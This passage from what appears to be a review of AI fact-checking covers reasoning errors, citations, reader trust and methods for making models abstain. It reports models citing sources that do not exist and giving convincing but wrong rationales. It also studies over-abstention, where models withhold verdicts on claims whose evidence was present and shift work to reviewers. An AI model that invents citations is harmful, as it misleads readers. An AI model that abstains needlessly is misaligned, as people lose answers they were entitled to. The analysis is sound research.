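The large difference on EntityQuestions may not be causal, because a question about an obscure person is more likely to produce both false facts in the reasoning and a wrong answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared answers to the same question with and without false facts in the reasoning, using only questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.86 for EntityQuestions and 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified. If the line passes through the origin, a slope of 1 would mean no effect, and the EntityQuestions slope would mean that a 50% success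 rate without false facts falls to about 43% with them.

Much of the 39-point difference therefore probably reflects how hard the questions were. Even comparing attempts at the same question doesn't prove that false facts cause wrong answers, since an attempt that starts badly could produce both. A stronger test would insert a false fact into otherwise identical reasoning. Devasier's experiment with faulty justifications comes closer to that, though it used a different model.

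About a third of the EntityQuestions answers that followed a false fact were still right, so a reader who finds the false fact has good reason to distrust the rationale but can't conclude that the answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues also found six fact-checking cases in which GPT-4o's search returned nothing and the model gave the right verdict with wrong reasoning.

### What a citation can show

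A citation gives readers something to check, but it can fail to support a verdict in three ways. The source may not exist, as when Meta AI cited a report that *Le Point* had never published. It may exist but have nothing to do with the claim. Or it may be on the right subject but still not support the sentence, as when GPT-4o used a snippet about Bruce Liu and Chopin's second concerto to dispute a claim about the first. Readers have to open the page and read the relevant passage to rule out all three problems.

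Even a citation that passes these checks may not have influenced the verdict. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama on complete evidence. It usually cited a sentence that supported its verdict, but it seldom changed the verdict when they deleted the sentences it had cited.

Checking citations is more revealing when the evidence is inconclusive. If no available page settles a claim, any source a model cites for a firm verdict must be invented, irrelevant or insufficient, and a careful reader can discover this. For the Elderwick fair, looking up the supposed *Gazette* report would show that it doesn't exist. The answer that no source reports the move is harder to check because it cites nothing.

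### How well readers judge the reasons

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether written reasons help readers decide whether to trust an answer. They showed 19 undergraduates a model's answers to competition-level maths problems, some with the reasoning and some without. The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers without reasoning and 80.9% of those with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that the reasoning did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

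They then used three language models as substitute readers on a larger set of questions. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time too. The researchers therefore divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader without the reasoning judged it correctly. Their score is the average accuracy, with the reasoning, across the four groups:

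v = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

TP stands for right answers that the reader first accepted and FP for wrong ones. FN stands for right answers that the reader first rejected and TN for wrong ones. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

The scores for three small models answering factual questions were between 0.625 and 0.685. More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Training on human preferences seemed to have a similar effect. When Tulu 3.1 8B answered school maths problems, substitute readers who had first accepted a wrong answer caught the error 71.7% of the time before the model had this training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes bad reasoning more fluent, which removes clues that something is wrong.

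Neither changing the style nor making uncertain answers sound uncertain reliably helped on factual questions, because the models often failed to detect their own errors. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 when a stronger model added new information by checking each statement and marking the doubtful ones. These results come from models acting as readers. The human test covered only maths, where students can check the working themselves, but a reader can't check a remembered police report that way.

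The *CANDY* study includes a test in which 48 people, with education ranging from elementary school to a master's degree, checked news claims. Some worked alone, and others had web search, GPT-4o or both. The table shows their accuracy on 70 claims that were newer than GPT-4o's training data. By itself, GPT-4o scored 71%.

| Education | Alone | Web search | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
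| Elementary school | 61.7% | 72.3% | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Middle school | 66.3% | 76.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Undergraduate | 72.3% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 85.0% |
| Master's | 72.7% | 82.0% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

Guo, Yang and colleagues conclude that help from GPT-4o was consistently better than web search, but the undergraduates did slightly better with web search on these claims. Each figure comes from about three people, so such small differences mean little. The improvement over working alone is larger and appears in every group.

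Wrong verdicts with convincing reasons can do harm even when average accuracy improves. The study doesn't report separate results for the claims GPT-4o got wrong, but its totals set a lower limit on how many of those errors people caught. If GPT-4o gave participants the same verdicts as it gave by itself, it was wrong on 29% of the claims. People with an elementary-school education must have overruled at least 11% of those wrong verdicts to reach 74.3% accuracy, and people with a master's degree at least 40% to reach 82.7%. The true shares could be higher, since participants may also have rejected some correct verdicts.

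## What makes fact-checkers abstain, and what it costs

Readers miss many wrong verdicts that come with convincing reasons, so it would be safer for the fact-checker to abstain. But a fact-checker can avoid every unsupported verdict by never giving a verdict. A fair assessment of any remedy must therefore count both the unsupported verdicts it prevents and the correct verdicts it loses.

Studies usually report coverage, the share of claims that receive a decisive verdict, and selective accuracy, the share of those verdicts that are right. If a study counts every abstention as an error, overall accuracy is the product of the two. For example, coverage of 80% and selective accuracy of 90% give an overall accuracy of 72%.

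Selective accuracy doesn't measure grounding, because a verdict counts as correct even if it comes from a lucky guess or an accurate memory. A remedy can therefore prevent many unsupported verdicts without improving selective accuracy.

### Training with the evidence removed

Deng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made Llama-3.1-8B keep its verdicts after they deleted the evidence. Their remedy, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), uses each training claim twice. With all the sentences present, the model must give the correct label and cite the evidence. With the evidence sentences removed, it must answer "not enough information" and cite nothing.

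Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −log P(y, E | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S∖E)

Here c is the claim, S is the full set of sentences, E is the evidence in S, and y is the correct label. S∖E is S without E, NEI stands for "not enough information", and ∅ means no citations. Each term is zero when the model gives the desired answer a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls.

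Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when it has the evidence, but gives abstention a probability of only 0.1 when it doesn't. Its loss is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41, almost all of it from the second term. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so the same model would have a nearly perfect loss of 0.11.

The method needs a complete list of the evidence. If annotators missed a supporting sentence, it stays in the second version of the claim, and training teaches the model to abstain when it should not. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models look for further evidence and added any sentence that at least two of them chose.

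The table compares REAL with ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show the share of claims that kept their correct original label after one deletion.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, REAL | Label kept, ordinary | Label kept, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18% | 95.66% | 85.8% | 0.9% |
| SciFact | 90.04% | 89.39% | 81.2% | 7.0% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45% | 74.86% | 81.1% | 3.3% |
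| Check-COVID | 87.91% | 88.90% | 79.8% | 6.5% |

REAL lost about five correct verdicts per thousand claims on FEVER and 96 per thousand on Climate-FEVER. Training on examples with missing evidence seems to have caused the losses, since a version trained on the same fuller evidence lists but without those examples scored 84.79%. A model trained on coherent Wikipedia pages may classify Climate-FEVER's isolated sentences as insufficient evidence.

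Whether abstaining is worth the loss of some correct verdicts depends on how often evidence is missing. If an unsupported verdict does as much harm as losing a correct one, REAL is the better choice on the Climate-FEVER figures when the decisive evidence is missing for more than about 11% of claims. For FEVER, the threshold is below 1%.

This calculation counts every verdict that stays the same after a deletion as a fault, even though all of these verdicts match the annotators' label. Someone who accepts the model's memory as a source would consider them correct verdicts that REAL discards. Sun and colleagues' arbitration method instead falls back on memory when the evidence seems unreliable.

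Another objection is that Deng and colleagues tested REAL with nearly the same intervention they had used to train it. In training they deleted marked sentences, and in the FEVER test they deleted cited sentences, which included 86% of the marked ones. The results do carry over to three datasets the model had not trained on, and to a Qwen model. The training examples are also harder than an empty search, because deleting the decisive sentence from a page about Queen still leaves other text about Queen.

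But the study left out "not enough information" claims, so it doesn't show how REAL handles contradictory sources or claims that no source settles. A simple next test would be to run the trained model on FEVER's "not enough information" claims.

Developers can also teach a model to abstain through rewards, which are scores it is trained to increase. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes such a scheme for question answering. On an answerable question, the model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, it gets 0.3 for abstaining and more if it correctly explains what is missing.

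The penalty guards against excessive caution, but it also discourages models from admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has no chance of answering correctly and can't explain what is missing. If u is the probability that the question is unanswerable, abstaining earns 0.3u − (1 − u) on average, which is positive only when u is above 77%. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers, which would encourage the model to abstain.

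*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Those experiments did not involve fact-checking either.

### Offering an "uncertain" verdict

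A developer who can't retrain a model can still give it a way to abstain. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 can search the web, search academic papers and run code for up to eight rounds. It then labels the claim "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". The model itself judges when the evidence is too weak, without using a formula.

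Yang tested the system on ECE-Bench, a set of 57 true and 38 false claims on subjects from geography to medicine. The same model also checked the claims using three simpler methods, without deferring any claims. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 92 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 96.8% |
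| Memory, with written reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 96.8% |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 97.9% |
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | 87 | 2 | 6 | 93.7% | 97.8% |

Evidence Chain Evaluation deferred six claims and made two errors, the same number as plain web search. Abstaining therefore left it with six fewer correct verdicts than web search and no fewer errors. Since web search made only two errors, it must have answered at least four of the six deferred claims correctly. No penalty for wrong answers, however large, would make Evidence Chain Evaluation score higher than web search on these results.

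Yang presents the six deferrals as caution about weak evidence, because the system had classed the sources for five of them as web pages, news or forums. But it classed the sources for most of the other claims the same way. Three of the deferred claims were true and three were false, so the system was not simply abstaining in place of answering "refuted".

The benchmark is a poor test of grounding. GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right without searching, so a remedy had only three errors to correct. Every claim also had a known answer, so "uncertain" could never be right. A better test would include claims that the available sources don't settle, and would record how often each method gave an unsupported verdict on them.

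### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

A separate program can also decide whether to abstain by judging whether the evidence is enough. This is harder than judging whether each passage is relevant. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage says that Mira founded Acme, another that she was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is in France. Without the third, the other two are still relevant but don't settle the claim.

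Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, built a checker for this problem. It receives a question, a proposed answer and the retrieved passages, and works in three steps:

1. A small language model estimates how likely each passage is to support the answer, refute it or do neither.
2. The program summarises these estimates across all the passages, including how strong the best support is and how much the passages disagree.
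3. A simple classifier uses the summary to label the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported.

The system gives the answer only if the label is "supported" and the score s = P(supported) − βu reaches a threshold. Here u measures uncertainty, including disagreement between passages, and β sets how much u lowers the score.

Qiu and colleagues tested the checker on 4,026 examples made from questions that require several facts. They removed necessary facts from some examples, replaced the evidence with irrelevant passages in others, and altered some answers so that the evidence contradicted them. After a final adjustment of its probabilities, the checker had a macro F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.65 for averaging the scores of the separate passages. On a sample of 438 examples, the unadjusted checker scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.73.

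They also varied how many answers the system gave. The table gives the unadjusted checker's published error rates as approximate counts per 100 examples.

| Answers given | Supported by the evidence | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 70 | 32 | 38 |

Going from 30 answers to 50 adds about seven supported answers and thirteen unsupported ones. Beyond 50, almost every extra answer is unsupported, probably because only about a third of the examples had a supported answer. At 30 answers, averaging the passage scores would have produced 22 supported answers and eight unsupported ones, so the checker did better.

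These examples are artificial, and a program that only measured word overlap reached a macro F1 of 0.61 on them. The advantage disappeared on HaluBench, a collection of answers marked as safe or unsafe, where SURE-RAG had an F1 of 0.33 for detecting unsafe answers and GPT-4o had 0.74. A developer would need to test such a checker on the kind of evidence it will be used on.

In *SURE-RAG*, the system abstains both when the evidence refutes an answer and when the evidence does not sufficiently support it. A fact-checker has to distinguish these cases, because readers need to know when a claim has been refuted.

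In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into conditions and test each one. A language model writes the conditions, typically two to four, and marks some as critical. Another model compares each condition with the evidence and finds it supported, contradicted or missing. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the verdict is "refuted". If it supports every critical condition, the verdict is "supported". Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". The system can also withhold any of these verdicts if its confidence is low.

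On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding the least confident 10% or 20% of answers raised the error rate among the remaining answers for all six models in a study by Abdaljalil and colleagues. With Flan-T5-large, a Google model, writing the conditions, 44.0% of answers were wrong when the system answered everything, 45.1% when it withheld the least confident tenth, and 46.3% when it withheld a fifth. The paper concludes that abstaining substantially reduces errors at moderate coverage, but its PubMedQA results don't show this at 80% or 90% coverage.

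The cause may be that the system bases its confidence on the critical condition with the clearest evidence, even if others have none. For PubMedQA, it also answers "yes" if at least one critical condition is supported and no other is contradicted. Under this rule, good evidence that Elderwick held a fair could lead to a confident "yes" on whether the fair moved indoors.

On SciFact, withholding a fifth of the answers lowered the error rate from about 60% to 50%, but the result is hard to interpret because every test claim must have had the label "not enough information". Accuracy was 100% when the researchers switched off the evidence check, so that the system always gave that answer, and 0% when they prevented the system from giving it.

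If the labels are correct, the full system gave a decisive verdict on about 60% of the claims on which it should have abstained. But if the claims came from SciFact's test split, "not enough information" may only be a placeholder, because that split's labels are not public. Deng and colleagues left the split out for that reason.

### When caution costs too much

The choice of model can affect how often a fact-checker abstains as much as any added procedure. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. The evidence for each claim mixed annotators' answers about it with passages written for other claims. Two of the models then repeated the task with only the unrelated passages.

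The table counts "conflicting evidence" as a verdict, as the study does. The numbers of right and wrong verdicts were calculated from the study's results for each label.

| Model | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Verdicts without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 153 | 50 | 68% | 75% | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 118 | 28 | 49% | 81% | 21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 121 | 38 | 53% | 76% | Not tested |
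| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 57 | 22 | 26% | 72% | Not tested |

Replacing the 9-billion-parameter Qwen with the 27-billion-parameter one prevented 22 verdicts when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was present, it also prevented 22 wrong verdicts but lost 35 right ones. If each right verdict earns one point and each wrong one loses k points, the smaller model scores 153 − 50k with the evidence present and the larger one scores 118 − 28k. The larger model therefore scores higher with the evidence present only if k is above 35/22, or about 1.6.

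Many of the lost verdicts came from a strict reading. One claim named two men who were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the jail sentences but didn't name the men, so the larger model abstained. The smaller model answered "supported", as the annotators had. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model was following its instructions.

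Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models "moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely". A measure from signal-detection theory, d′, supports this. It compares how often a model gives a verdict with and without the evidence, adjusting for its general readiness to answer, and is higher when the model distinguishes the two situations better. The figures give a d′ of about 1.5 for the smaller Qwen and 1.4 for the larger. Both could distinguish the situations to some extent, but the larger was no better at it and gave fewer verdicts in both.

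This doesn't show that larger models are generally more cautious, because the researchers developed the prompt with the smaller Qwen and ran every model in compressed form with its reasoning switched off.

Nemotron abstained most and still had the lowest selective accuracy. It gave 61 fewer right verdicts than the larger Qwen model and only six fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does more than ten times as much harm as a right one does good. Abstaining helps when the system would otherwise have been wrong, and that was seldom true of the claims Nemotron left out.

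### Who handles the deferred claims

Yang points out that when a fact-checker abstains, the burden of deciding can shift to human reviewers. The larger Qwen answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, but annotators had given 113 of those a different label. Reviewers would therefore have spent most of their time on claims whose evidence was already in the file.

Passing the claim to another model is cheaper, but it can bring the unsupported verdicts back. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this with a procedure called a Tribunal. Two model calls propose quotations for and against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. Another model call, the auditor, then judges what each quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains if none do.

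With the smaller Qwen in every role, the Tribunal alone got 164 of the 300 labels right, fewer than the 186 from a single reading by the same model. The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the single reading was right on 63 of them. When the researchers used the single reading wherever the Tribunal reached no verdict, the total rose to 195. Asking the model five times and taking a majority vote did about as well, with 196.

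The combination did worse when the evidence was missing. The Tribunal gave verdicts on 38 claims and the single reading on 43, but the combination gave verdicts on 58, because either one could supply a verdict where the other had abstained. The Tribunal once judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals to be refuted, citing a passage about a different story, which involved a prank website called React 365. Checking that the quotation was real could not catch this error.

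Rules that can only change verdicts to abstentions avoid this problem, but they also overturned correct verdicts in Pavlíček and colleagues' study of where errors arise. If a system passes claims on, its error count has to include errors from every step, including the final answer.

A fact-checker can also publish its abstention, but this may affect what readers believe. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which fact-checks written by a language model did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones, and "unsure" answers still influenced readers. They also report that professional fact-checkers want automated explanations to state what is uncertain or missing.

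When a fact-checker abstains and states what evidence is missing, a reviewer knows where to start. For the bacon claim, a reviewer would only need to confirm two names in a court report. For the Elderwick fair, a local reporter who read "no source mentions the venue" would know to ring the town council, and no further web search could replace that call.
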